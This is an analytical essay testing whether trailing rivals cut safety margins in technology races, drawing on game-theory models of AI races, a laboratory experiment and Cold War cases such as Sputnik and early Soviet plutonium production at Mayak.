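# Do trailing competitors cut safety margins in technology races? Evidence from the Cold War

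## The claim about trailing competitors and the Cold War record

A technology race is a contest in which rivals try to reach the same technical goal first. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union ran several such races at once, competing to build atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs, long-range missiles and missile-carrying submarines, and then to put people into space and on the Moon. Both countries lost workers, sailors or crews in accidents during these races.

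Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived interest in how far the rivalry was to blame. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the United States and China could fall into a race to the bottom, in which each side lowers its safety standards because the other has done so or may do so. They argue that careless development is faster and easier than careful development, so the least careful developer may finish first, and the fear of losing to it could push otherwise responsible developers to cut corners. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes a similar pressure on companies, because a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a firm that does not.

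### Two claims, and a weaker one

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) argues that a competitor that is capable but behind has strong reasons to cut safety to catch up, and that the leader may then take more risk too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how the leader and other competitors might respond in a race among companies. One developer shortens its safety tests, the rest feel pressure to follow, and all of them end up spending less on safety than they would like while holding roughly the same places.

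A good deal of policy rests on the first claim. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should race hard because a comfortable lead would let it use part of that lead to work on safety. This follows the same logic as the claim that laggards are careless, since both imply that a developer can take more care when it is further ahead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a lead would be used this way, because the American government wants dominance in AI but has shown little concern for whether the resulting systems would be safe.

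Both claims are stronger than the common observation that competition makes everyone hurry, whatever their place in the race. The first is that the same organisation takes less care when it is behind than when it is ahead. The second is that the leader lowers its safety margins in response to the laggard's move. Hurrying need not reduce safety, because a manager who is short of time can hire more people, run jobs in parallel or settle for a simpler product. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that legal liability, coordination between rivals and the commercial value of a reliable product can offset competitive pressure, so anyone who blames competition for a loss of safety has to show that it was the cause in that particular case.

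The Soviet Union hurried to launch the first satellite without an obvious cut in safety. *Challenge to Apollo* (Siddiqi, 2000), a history of the Soviet space programme, describes how Sergei Korolev, chief designer of the R-7 missile, planned to launch a scientific observatory of more than a tonne, but by autumn 1956 it was late. That September the US Army fired a Jupiter C missile from Florida to test re-entry, and Korolev mistook the flight for a secret attempt to orbit a satellite. In January 1957 he wrote to the government, citing the supposed American attempt, and asked to launch two small, simple satellites first. The government agreed in February, on condition that the R-7 make one or two fully successful flights beforehand. Korolev saved time by giving up instruments. Competition was only part of his reason, because the R-7's engines were also performing too poorly to lift the observatory.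 Sputnik went up on 4 October 1957.

### Terms

Korolev's mistake is an example of *perceived position*, or where a side believes it stands in a race. People act on this belief, which can differ a good deal from the side's actual position.

The *trailing side*, or laggard, in a race is the competitor further from the goal on a given date, and the *leading side*, or leader, is the one closer to it. When Yuri Gagarin flew on 12 April 1961, the United States was the trailing side in the race to put a person into orbit but the leading side in hydrogen bombs.

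A *safety margin* is anything that helps prevent a fault from causing harm: tests, spare capacity, protective equipment, distance or time. The R-7's engineers, for instance, kept a margin by firing its complete stages on test stands at Zagorsk, near Moscow, before the first flight, even though the programme was months behind schedule.

*Private harm* falls only on the side that caused the accident. The Apollo 1 fire of January 1967 killed three American astronauts and did no damage to the Soviet Union. *Shared harm* falls on both sides. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the oceans, which would have destroyed complex life everywhere. His calculations were flawed, but Stafford and colleagues recount that some worry lasted until the first atomic test in July 1945, and that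 the physicists went ahead anyway. Stafford and colleagues add that fear of a German bomb was part of the reason for building one, though Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

The difference between private and shared harm matters because it affects how much a reckless side stands to lose. A country that kills its own crew bears all the harm itself, including the delay to its programme. When some of the harm falls on the rival and on bystanders, a side that counts only its own losses will accept too much risk. Evidence about one kind of harm may therefore not apply to the other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a laboratory race between paid volunteers in which an unsafe choice put only the player who made it at risk.

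### Who led, 1945–1969

Which country trailed during the Cold War depended on the field, and in several fields it also depends on which milestone one counts.

| Field | United States | Soviet Union | Leading side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs | First test, July 1945 | First test, August 1949 | United States |
| Hydrogen bombs | First full-scale device, November 1952 | Partial design, August 1953; two-stage bomb, November 1955 | United States |
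| Intercontinental missiles | First full-range flight, November 1958; first on alert, October 1959 | First full-range flight, August 1957; first on alert, December 1959 | Soviet Union in flight tests; United States in deployment |
| Missile submarines | First patrol by a nuclear-powered missile submarine, November 1960 | First ballistic missile fired from a submarine, September 1955; first boats comparable to the American ones, 1967 | Soviet Union at first; United States from 1960 |
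| Crewed spaceflight | First orbital flight, February 1962; first rendezvous, December 1965; first docking, March 1966 | First orbital flight, April 1961; first spacewalk, March 1965 | Soviet Union until 1965; then United States |
| The Moon | First crew around the Moon, December 1968; first landing by a crew, July 1969 | First probe to hit the Moon, September 1959; first soft landing by a probe, February 1966 | Soviet Union with early probes; United States with crews |

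It is hard to say which side trailed in missiles. The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile more than a year before the United States flew one to full range, and many Americans concluded that they were badly behind. But that missile, the R-7, was a poor weapon. According to Siddiqi, crews needed eight to ten hours to fuel it even in the best case, its launch pads were expensive and easy to spot from the air, and the Soviet Union built only four pads, one of which it used for space launches. So in 1960 the Soviet Union had the more famous rocket but the weaker missile force, and each government could find reasons to think it trailed.

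Spaceflight is more useful for testing the first claim because the lead passed from the Soviet Union to the United States while many of the same organisations stayed in place. If being behind makes people careless, Soviet managers should have become less careful after 1965, and American managers more careful.

### How each side ran its programmes

The Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers, the Soviet government, authorised major projects by decree. Ministries ran the factories and institutes, while design bureaus, each led by a chief designer, developed the weapons and spacecraft. For a series of tests or launches, the government appointed a State Commission, a temporary body of officials, officers and designers that approved and oversaw the work. The R-7's commission of August 1956 had fourteen members: a senior official of the missile industry as chairman, Korolev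 as his deputy and technical leader, three military officers, five more chief designers and four other government and industry officials. The designers who most wanted the missile to fly therefore held six of the fourteen seats on the commission that decided whether it was ready.

Nobody below the Party leadership was in charge of the whole Soviet space effort. In May 1959 Korolev and the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh asked for a central institute to design spacecraft and a council to direct all the work, but got only an advisory council. Most of the money came through the Ministry of Defence, which wanted missiles. *The Missile Design Bureaux and Soviet Manned Space Policy* (Barry, 1996) concludes that a handful of Party leaders controlled crewed spaceflight throughout the 1960s and used it for political ends, and that the chief designers' influence shrank after 1960.

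The American system divided authority among more institutions. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, developed nuclear weapons, while the armed services ran missiles and submarines. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), which began work in 1958, ran civilian spaceflight. Private contractors built most of the hardware. Congress approved the funding each year and could call officials to explain a failure. Reporters watched NASA's crewed launches live, so a disaster on the pad would have been public within minutes. Weapons work was far more secret, and outsiders often learned of accidents late or only in part.

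The Soviet Union announced space missions only once they had begun or succeeded, and it kept its failures secret. American intelligence got the technology roughly right but understood the management poorly. Siddiqi (2008) relates in *Soviet Rocket Man was Known in the West* that in April 1961 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) still thought an inter-agency commission on interplanetary travel directed the Soviet programme. In the formal model that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) present in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, what rivals know about each other's capability changes the risks they take, so such ignorance can affect how dangerous a race becomes.

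### Choosing and reading the cases

Seven cases test the two claims:

- Soviet plutonium production after 1946
- the explosion of the R-16 missile in 1960
- the nuclear submarines K-19 and USS *Thresher*
- the first crewed spaceflights
- the fatal Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1 missions of 1967
- the last stage of the Moon race in 1968 and 1969
- American nuclear weapons and bomber alerts

They cover both countries, both positions in a race, and private as well as shared harm.

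The main danger in using such cases is that people remember accidents and forget hurried projects that ended well. Investigators look for skipped tests after an explosion, but not after a successful launch. Suppose a hundred late projects cut their tests and five of them blew up. A historian who studied only the explosions would find cut tests behind all five and might conclude that cutting tests leads to disaster, even though the other 95 projects did not blow up. Studying only explosions also could not show whether laggards cut more tests than leaders. For this reason, the seven cases include restraint by a trailing side, such as the Soviet decision not to send cosmonauts around the Moon in 1968, as well as large risks that the United States took while it was ahead. Seven hand-picked cases still cannot show how often laggards cut safety, but they can show whether the proposed mechanism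 operated and under what conditions it failed to.

An accident during a race may also have nothing to do with the race, because organisations can erode their own safety margins without pressure from a rival. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites two disasters from 1986, the break-up of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the explosion of the Chernobyl reactor. The space race had largely faded by then, and no foreign competitor was pressing the operators at Chernobyl.

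The Soviet evidence also has problems. Censorship shaped nearly everything that Soviet authors published on the space programme before 1988. The archives and memoirs that came out afterwards overturned much of the earlier history, but Siddiqi warns that participants still give contradictory accounts of the same events. A designer who writes that the Kremlin forced him to launch may be right, but he also has a reason to shift the blame.

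Some critics reject the comparison with AI because AI is a general-purpose technology and private companies do much of the work. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them use that history as a source of concepts or as evidence of what is unlikely to work, and neither use requires a close resemblance. The Cold War can likewise serve as a check on a general claim about how competitors behave.

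The same five questions apply to every case:

1. Which side was behind, and who believed it?
2. Which safety margin did people cut or keep?
3. Did the rival, a date or the institution itself drive the choice?
4. Would the margin have prevented the accident?
5. What did the other side do next?

The third question is often the hardest, because pressure from a rival usually reached engineers as pressure from their own superiors. According to a later part of the same NASA history, the chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised Soviet weapons and space work, held a meeting in August 1965 at which he criticised almost every part of the space programme and singled out one design bureau for its enormous delays. An engineer facing such criticism might have rushed to beat the Americans or to avoid another reprimand.

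Soviet secrecy also matters for the fifth question, which bears on the claim about leaders. A leader can copy a laggard's lower standards only if it knows about them, and American officials rarely knew which tests a Soviet design bureau had skipped. They could see only the results, such as a satellite or a cosmonaut in orbit. If the United States took more risk in response to the Soviet Union, it was probably responding to those results, and it might have done the same even if Soviet engineers had been perfectly careful.

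## What formal models and a laboratory race predict

Game theorists model a race by specifying what each competitor can do, what it knows and what it stands to win or lose. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no competitor would want to change given what the others are doing. Several such models deal with technologies that are dangerous to rush. Rivalry can reduce safety in all of them, but in some the danger comes mainly from a competitor that has fallen behind, and in others from a leader with a rival close behind it.

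### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, though the model fits any race in which coming first is worth a great deal. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Subtracting s is a simple way to represent the *safety-performance trade-off*, the choice between a faster or more capable result and a safer one. The winner then uses its technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

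A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, or how bad the team thinks it would be for the rival to win. If e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can let the leader win, which is worth s × (1 − e) to the runner-up. The runner-up can instead overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and winning would then be worth about s − Δ. Overtaking is the better choice only if s − Δ is larger than s × (1 − e), or equivalently, if s is larger than Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without provoking a challenge. If Δ/e is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

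With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives the leader a safety level of 0.2, and a lead of 0.4 gives 0.8. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who built a more general version of the model, calculated that the runner-up chooses 1 − e times the leader's safety level, or half in this example.

| Lead (Δ), with e = 0.5 | Leader's safety | Runner-up's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 80% |
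| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |

The table partly supports the claim that laggards are careless, since the runner-up always takes less care than the leader. But the runner-up never wins, so its low safety matters only as a threat that makes the leader hurry, and any disaster comes from the leader's own choice. Both sides also take more care as the gap widens, so a team that starts level with its rival and then drops well behind becomes more careful in this model. This is the opposite of the usual claim that falling behind makes a competitor reckless.

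The result depends on the assumptions that the higher score always wins and that the race then ends. Few Cold War races met both conditions. For example, the Soviet Union kept developing hydrogen bombs after the United States tested one first.

### What each side knows

Cold War rivals rarely knew each other's capability, and Armstrong and colleagues find a different pattern when each team knows only its own. In a race between two teams, a team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. If e = 0.5, a weak team with a capability of 0.3 chooses 0.2, while a strong team with a capability of 1.2 chooses 0.8. The weak team takes more risk because it is probably behind. The strong team is careful even when its rival is close behind, because it doesn't know that.

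The more capable team still wins, so a weak team causes a disaster only when its rival is even weaker. This makes secrecy fairly safe in many cases. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the formulas give a 42% chance of disaster if both capabilities are public and 33% if each team knows only its own. If neither team knows even its own capability, the chance is zero, because each has the same prospects as its rival and too much to lose by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information about capability can be a hazard, but they also found that public information can be safer than private when enmity is low and capability counts for little.

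In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, luck also affects who wins. The more *decisive* the race, the more a higher score improves a side's chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 6, a side whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time, and at 50 it wins more than 99% of the time. When luck matters a lot, cutting safety does little to improve a side's chances, so less decisive races are usually safer.

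Luck also changes the effect of secrecy. Rivals who learn about each other compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but cut safety sharply if they turn out to be close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive. In the example they plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than secrecy below a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it.

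The paper illustrates its model with four episodes. It classes the missile race of the 1950s and the space race as high-risk, and South Africa's secret bomb programme and most countries' restraint under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as low-risk. These episodes fit the model only loosely. For the missile race, for example, the evidence is how many missiles the United States built, but a country can build many missiles carefully.

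An extension of the same model, in which the loser's safety also affects the total risk, is closer to how the Cold War worked. In the basic version only the winner ever uses the technology, whereas the Soviet Union and the United States both tested bombs and rockets. In the extended version, each side has less reason to be careful, because its caution slows it down just as much but controls only part of the danger. In the simplest case, where nobody knows their capability, enmity is 0.9 and both sides' precautions count equally, predicted safety is 45% lower than when only the winner's precautions count.

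### Waiting or deploying

Teams in these models choose once. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, two states can also wait until they understand a dangerous technology better. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, and in every period it has some chance of moving up a level. It then decides whether to wait or deploy, and how powerful a version to deploy. The most powerful version it can build has the best chance of winning and the greatest chance of causing a disaster. A version one level below its knowledge is weaker but safer. A state at the top level, however, has mastered the technology and can win without danger. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by e, which is always less than 1, so both states would rather lose than have a disaster.

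A laggard at level 1 whose rival is at level 2 has no safer version to fall back on, so it must either wait or deploy its best version at full risk. If that version would probably fail, deploying it adds danger for almost no chance of victory, and the laggard does better to wait. It also waits if it would not much mind losing. It gambles when it dreads the rival's victory and its existing technology has a decent chance of winning. Enmity and performance can partly make up for each other, so a very hostile state may gamble with poor technology that a less hostile one would not use. But if either enmity or performance falls below a minimum, the laggard waits however high the other is.

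If the gambler catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and the danger falls. A hostile race between capable rivals is therefore safer when they are level than when one is behind. This contradicts the result in the table above, where a tie was the worst case. The models differ mainly because Armstrong and colleagues assume that all caution slows a competitor down, while a state in the newer model can become safer by learning. Which model fits a historical case depends partly on whether the engineers lacked knowledge that more time would have given them, or had it and skipped the precaution anyway.

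Leaders sometimes take more risk too. A leader may deploy early to win before the laggard causes a disaster that would hurt both. When Stafford and colleagues extended their model to disasters that harm only the side that causes them, this motive disappeared, though the main results still held because each side still wanted to win. If this is right, the claim that leaders copy laggards should hold better for nuclear weapons than for spaceflight.

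The model also has an awkward implication for safety research, because making a technology safer can tempt states to use it sooner. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, Stafford and colleagues vary the risk that a state runs each time it deploys its most powerful version:

- Below about 17%, both states deploy their most powerful versions at once, whether ahead, behind or level.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits, and the states use their most powerful versions only if they draw level.
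- Above about 20%, the leader waits as well, and states that draw level use only the weaker, safer version.

If engineers cut the risk of each full-power attempt from 22% to 12% and the paper's other settings stay the same, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 13%, because two states that would have waited now both deploy. Once the risk per attempt is below 17%, further improvements make the race safer, since both states are already deploying at full power. When enmity is higher, the states are willing to deploy at higher risk, so a safety improvement is less likely to backfire.

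These percentages come from a preliminary working paper and from settings chosen for illustration. They also describe the safest equilibrium, so real rivals could be less safe. For the historical cases, the useful result is that a laggard gambles only if it already has something that might win.

### When a leader slows down

A leader might also slow down. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can develop a technology at any speed from zero to a fixed maximum. Safety research advances steadily in the background, at less than the firms' maximum speed. A disaster is possible only if the more advanced firm goes beyond what safety research can handle. It can then happen at any time, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

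They compare two strategies. Under *racing*, both firms always go at full speed. Under *pacing*, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader may pause and wait. Once the firms are level at the limit of what safety research can handle, they advance at the pace of that research. The follower's speed adds no danger, because only the most advanced technology creates risk. It also helps sustain pacing, because a leader has less to gain by waiting for a slow follower.

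Whether pacing can last depends on the danger of racing compared with the profit from it. Let g be the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' maximum speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard, and prove that:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not;
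- between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria;
- above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. In the range between them, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring this about alone. In one example in this range, a leader that slows down against a rival who never will gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough for the leader to keep racing.

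Secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide its progress until it deploys a product can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. Fudenberg and Koh show that at moderate levels of danger, pacing survives only if the delay before the rival notices is short enough, while at high levels it survives any delay. The Soviet habit of announcing missions only after launch created this kind of delay. The model assumes that both sides know how dangerous the technology is and would suffer equally from a disaster, so it applies better to nuclear war than to a fire in a spacecraft.

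Even a close race can be slow. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. If every laboratory published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and all three would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. The danger of a narrow gap therefore comes from the chance of breaking away. Gan fitted the model so that, without such openness, the racing laboratories pass through the critical period of development in 18 months, a figure taken from a published scenario. The model predicts that a common rule would lengthen this period to 69 months. Restraint by one laboratory achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

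Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, and must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, firms above a certain market size race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Splitting the same total resources among more firms also shifts spending from safety to speed. The Cold War cases cannot test this effect of adding competitors because they have only two national competitors.

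### Why losers gamble

The idea that a losing competitor takes risks is older than the debate about AI. If a leader will score 60, a runner-up whose careful plan is certain to score 50 will lose. A gamble that is equally likely to score 30 or 70 has the same average, but it wins half the time. A hockey team that is a goal down near the end takes off its goalkeeper for the same reason. The leader would rather avoid risk, because an unexpected result could only turn its win into a loss.

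Experiments mostly agree. In the tournament and contest studies that Fernández Domingos and Han review, people often took more risk when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took most of the prize. The results also varied with the rules, people's standing relative to others, and whether they had won or lost before.

The argument assumes that losing badly is no worse than losing narrowly. A runner-up loses whether it scores 30 or 50, so it can ignore the difference. But a space programme that loses a crew is worse off than one that comes second with its crew alive, and it may fall further behind while it investigates. Harm to the programme itself should make a laggard more cautious than the argument implies, provided that its leaders expect to suffer from it. Officials who will lose their jobs for coming second might not see a fatal accident as much worse for them.

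Fudenberg and Koh note that economists who study patent races have also described laggards who become discouraged. A firm that sees little chance of catching up may cut its research and leave the field to the leader. The size of the gap therefore matters in historical cases, because the same theory of self-interest predicts that a laggard will gamble at one distance and give up at another.

### A laboratory race

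Fernández Domingos and Han ran a race with human players. They recruited 471 volunteers online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward by 1.5. Unsafe also paid slightly more each round. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players could see each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk.

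A player who won or tied the race could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum that the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups. A player in the 60% group who won after choosing Unsafe in half the rounds therefore had a 30% chance of losing everything.

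The experimenters had registered their main hypotheses in advance. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and each person's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how that person played. The data supported neither hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, and 64% of the time in the 10% group, which the experimenters added after seeing the earlier results.

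The finding in the title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The researchers looked for patterns after the registered tests had failed, which makes a chance result more likely. They estimated how the odds of an unsafe choice changed with how many steps a player was ahead of or behind the rival, and allowed that effect to depend on what both players had just done.

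They ran this full analysis in two versions. The version that controls for each player's first-round choice gives a coefficient for position of −0.296 (p = 0.048), which means each extra step ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is only just significant at the usual 0.05 level. The version that omits the first-round choice gives −0.238 (p = 0.113), and a further regression, of the type they had preregistered, gives −0.286 (p = 0.064). Neither is significant at that level.

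All three numbers apply only to players who had just chosen Safe against a rival who had also just chosen Safe. If the player's last move was Unsafe and the rival's was Safe, the effect of position changes sign in both full versions, to about +0.17 and +0.21, meaning that players were more likely to choose Unsafe again when they were ahead. In simpler versions with one position effect for all players, the coefficient is slightly positive (0.106 and 0.065) and not significant at the usual level. The data therefore do not show that trailing players in general took more risk.

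The results also do not rule out a tendency to take risks when behind. Choosing Unsafe moves a player ahead, so reckless players tend to be leading, which could hide such a tendency. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that, for similar reasons, the regressions show associations and not the effect of one round on the next. An experiment that randomly placed players ahead or behind would be a much better test.

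The rival's last move was a stronger predictor than position. In the two full versions, among players at the average position who had just chosen Safe, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by a factor of about 1.8 or 1.9 (p = 0.002 and 0.001). This result is also exploratory, but it holds up across the versions and fits the claim that leaders copy laggards better than the claim that laggards are careless. Players could copy each other because the screen showed them each other's choices, which Cold War rivals seldom saw.

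The rules of the game encouraged losing players to be reckless in two ways. Finishing half a step ahead was enough to win the whole prize, and only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, so someone who gambled and still lost the race lost nothing by gambling. In real races, accidents can happen to losers too. Each player's risk in the experiment was also entirely private, so the results have no bearing on shared harm.

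### Predictions for the historical cases

Several of these results contradict one another, and the historical record can help to choose between them:

1. If Stafford and colleagues are right, a hostile side cuts its safety margins when it is behind and has hardware that might win, and restores them after it catches up. A side without such hardware waits or gives up.
2. If the version in which every team knows its rivals' capability is right, margins on both sides are thinnest when the race is close, and the leader cuts its own as its lead shrinks.
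3. If the version in which each team knows only its own capability is right, a side takes risks when it thinks its own programme is weak, even if the rival is in fact no further ahead.
4. If the strongest pattern in the experiment carries over to governments, a side takes more risk after it sees its rival take one, whether it is ahead or behind.
5. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, a leader slows down when the shared danger is large enough, though hidden progress makes this harder at moderate levels of danger.
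6. If the rival is not the main cause, margins stay just as thin when no competitor is near, and they follow deadlines, budgets and habits inside the organisation.

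## Soviet plutonium production, 1946–1957

When the United States used two atomic bombs against Japan in August 1945, the Soviet Union had no working reactor and very little uranium, and its leaders knew that they were behind. Shamberg (2001) writes in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* that Stalin feared atomic blackmail and perhaps an attack. In *The Tragedy of I. V. Kurchatov*, Brokhovich (1997), a later director of the Soviet plutonium plant, says the task was to make a bomb before the Americans dropped one on the Soviet Union. He adds that the Americans expected the Soviets to need another five to ten years. Only the Soviet side therefore saw the gap as urgent, although both sides thought it was large.

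The plant, later known as Mayak, stood near the town of Kyshtym in the southern Urals. Construction began in 1946, and by 1948 about 45,000 people were working on it, many of them prisoners. A government decree of June 1946 had called for prototype bombs by September 1947, so the project was already behind schedule when Mayak's first reactor started in June 1948.

### How the plant made plutonium

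A production reactor turns a small part of its uranium fuel into plutonium. At Mayak, workers loaded about 40,000 uranium cylinders, each roughly 10 cm long with a thin aluminium casing, into more than 1,100 aluminium tubes that ran down through a stack of graphite. Uranium-235 nuclei release neutrons when they split. The graphite slows the neutrons, which helps them split more nuclei. Some of the neutrons enter uranium-238 and turn it into plutonium-239. Water flowing through the tubes carried away the heat. After about 100 days, the operators dropped the cylinders into a pool under the reactor, where the most short-lived and intensely radioactive substances decayed.

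The separation plant dissolved the cylinders in nitric acid and extracted the plutonium chemically. A tonne of fuel held only about 100 grams of plutonium, and Shamberg lists 11.6 tonnes of nitric acid and 11 tonnes of sodium acetate among the materials for processing that tonne. Nearly all the fission products, the radioactive fragments of split uranium, ended up in the liquid waste. A third plant turned the plutonium into metal and shaped it for the bomb.

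Reactor workers were exposed to gamma rays from outside the body. Workers in the separation and metal plants could also breathe in plutonium dust, which stays in the body for decades. These two plants employed about three-quarters of the people studied in *Risk of stomach cancer incidence in a cohort of Mayak PA workers* (2020). From the start, managers issued film badges to measure gamma rays, but nobody measured the plutonium inside workers' bodies until the 1960s, according to *Incidence risk of hepatobiliary malignant neoplasms in the cohort of workers chronically exposed to ionizing radiation* (2024).

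### Saving the fuel

The first reactor reached its full power of 100 megawatts on 22 June 1948. Its tubes were made of aluminium, which nobody had tested for long under such heat and radiation, and they soon corroded and leaked water into the graphite. Each leak stopped the reactor for up to ten hours while the operators dried the graphite with air (Diakov, *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*, 2011). By January 1949 leaks were so frequent that the managers shut the reactor down to replace every tube.

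They also had to decide what to do with the fuel. Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, describes two options in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*. The safer one was to drop the fuel cylinders into the pool as usual and send them on for separation. But the fall could break their casings and make them unfit for reuse, and the country did not have enough fresh uranium for a second load. The other option was to pull the cylinders up into the hall above the reactor, sort them by hand and put the sound ones back. Arkadii Kruglov, who worked at the plant, noted that this could not be done without irradiating the workers. Holloway (2004), in a review of Kruglov's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, described the book as the first detailed account of how the industry began.

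Four people decided to save the fuel: Lavrenty Beria, who ran the project for Stalin; Igor Kurchatov, its scientific head; and two senior officials. Male staff and thousands of prisoners worked around the clock in six-hour shifts and took out 39,000 cylinders in 39 days. Kurchatov went into the hall first and examined cylinders himself. Efim Slavsky, then the chief engineer, recalled that Kurchatov knew about the danger but the others knew nothing about it. Medvedev thinks the work had more victims than the Chernobyl disaster, but he has no figures, and no radiation readings from the hall are available.

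The safer option would have spared people most of the hand-sorting, though some would still have had to replace the tubes in a contaminated reactor. The delay it would have caused is harder to estimate. By Shamberg's figures, ore from central and eastern Europe contained 447 tonnes of uranium in 1948 and 979 tonnes in 1949. The reactor held at most about 150 tonnes, so a new load may have been only months away, including the time factories needed to refine it.

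The first bomb may not have depended on the rescued fuel, which probably contributed more to later bombs. Diakov estimates that the reactor made 16.5 kg of plutonium in 1948, and the American bomb that the Soviet designers copied used about 6 kg. Even if the separation plant had lost half the plutonium, enough would have remained for one bomb. The reactor restarted on 26 March 1949. Fuel that then spent 100 days in the reactor and a month in the pool would have come out in early August, when the metal plant was already finishing the parts for the first bomb.

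Kurchatov and his colleagues could not have known this in January, because nobody could calculate exactly how much plutonium the fuel contained. They also wanted a reserve. Their decision still fits the claim that a trailing side gives up safety to save time, because they could have waited for new uranium and rejected that option.

### What the workers received

Average yearly gamma doses to workers at Mayak were highest between 1948 and 1953, according to *Risk of malignant skin neoplasms in a cohort of workers occupationally exposed to ionizing radiation*. The average was 0.3 sieverts (Sv) in 1951, 15 times today's international limit for workers, which averages 0.02 Sv a year. It fell sharply over the next decade. About 17% of the workers received more than 1 Sv over their careers. A dose of about 1 Sv can cause radiation sickness if received at once.

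Workers at the separation plant received much higher doses than the average, with a mean of 1.13 Sv in 1951, according to Medvedev. He also cites official data showing that doctors diagnosed radiation sickness in 2,089 workers while the plant was establishing production. *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system due to occupational chronic radiation exposure* (2026), a study of 22,377 Mayak workers, counted only 43 who had acute radiation sickness after a burst of intense exposure. Most of the 2,089 therefore probably became ill from exposure over months or years.

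Prisoners had no dosimeters, so their doses are missing from this record. In 1951 two plant doctors treated 13 prisoners who had dug a trench in contaminated soil next to the separation plant. Three had acute radiation sickness, and one of them had received a fatal dose.

### Why copy the American bomb?

The same leaders who took this risk with workers' health were cautious about the bomb itself. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb in 1945. Yulii Khariton, the chief designer of the Soviet bomb, acknowledged in 1992 that the first Soviet device was a copy of it. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov nevertheless reject the idea that spies made the Soviet bomb. Soviet scientists still had to check the design by experiment and calculation, and engineers had to create an industry to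 produce the plutonium.

Copying removed one large uncertainty, because the American design had already worked. Shamberg reports estimates that it also saved about a year. An original design might have failed, and everyone involved understood that failure would be punished. Veterans of the project said that Beria had a list of the medals participants would receive if the test succeeded and the punishments they would face if it failed. In their account, the leading group would receive the highest civilian honour or be shot. The story is second-hand, but it is consistent with Beria's earlier threat to imprison engineers at the uranium enrichment plant if they did not solve their problems within three months.

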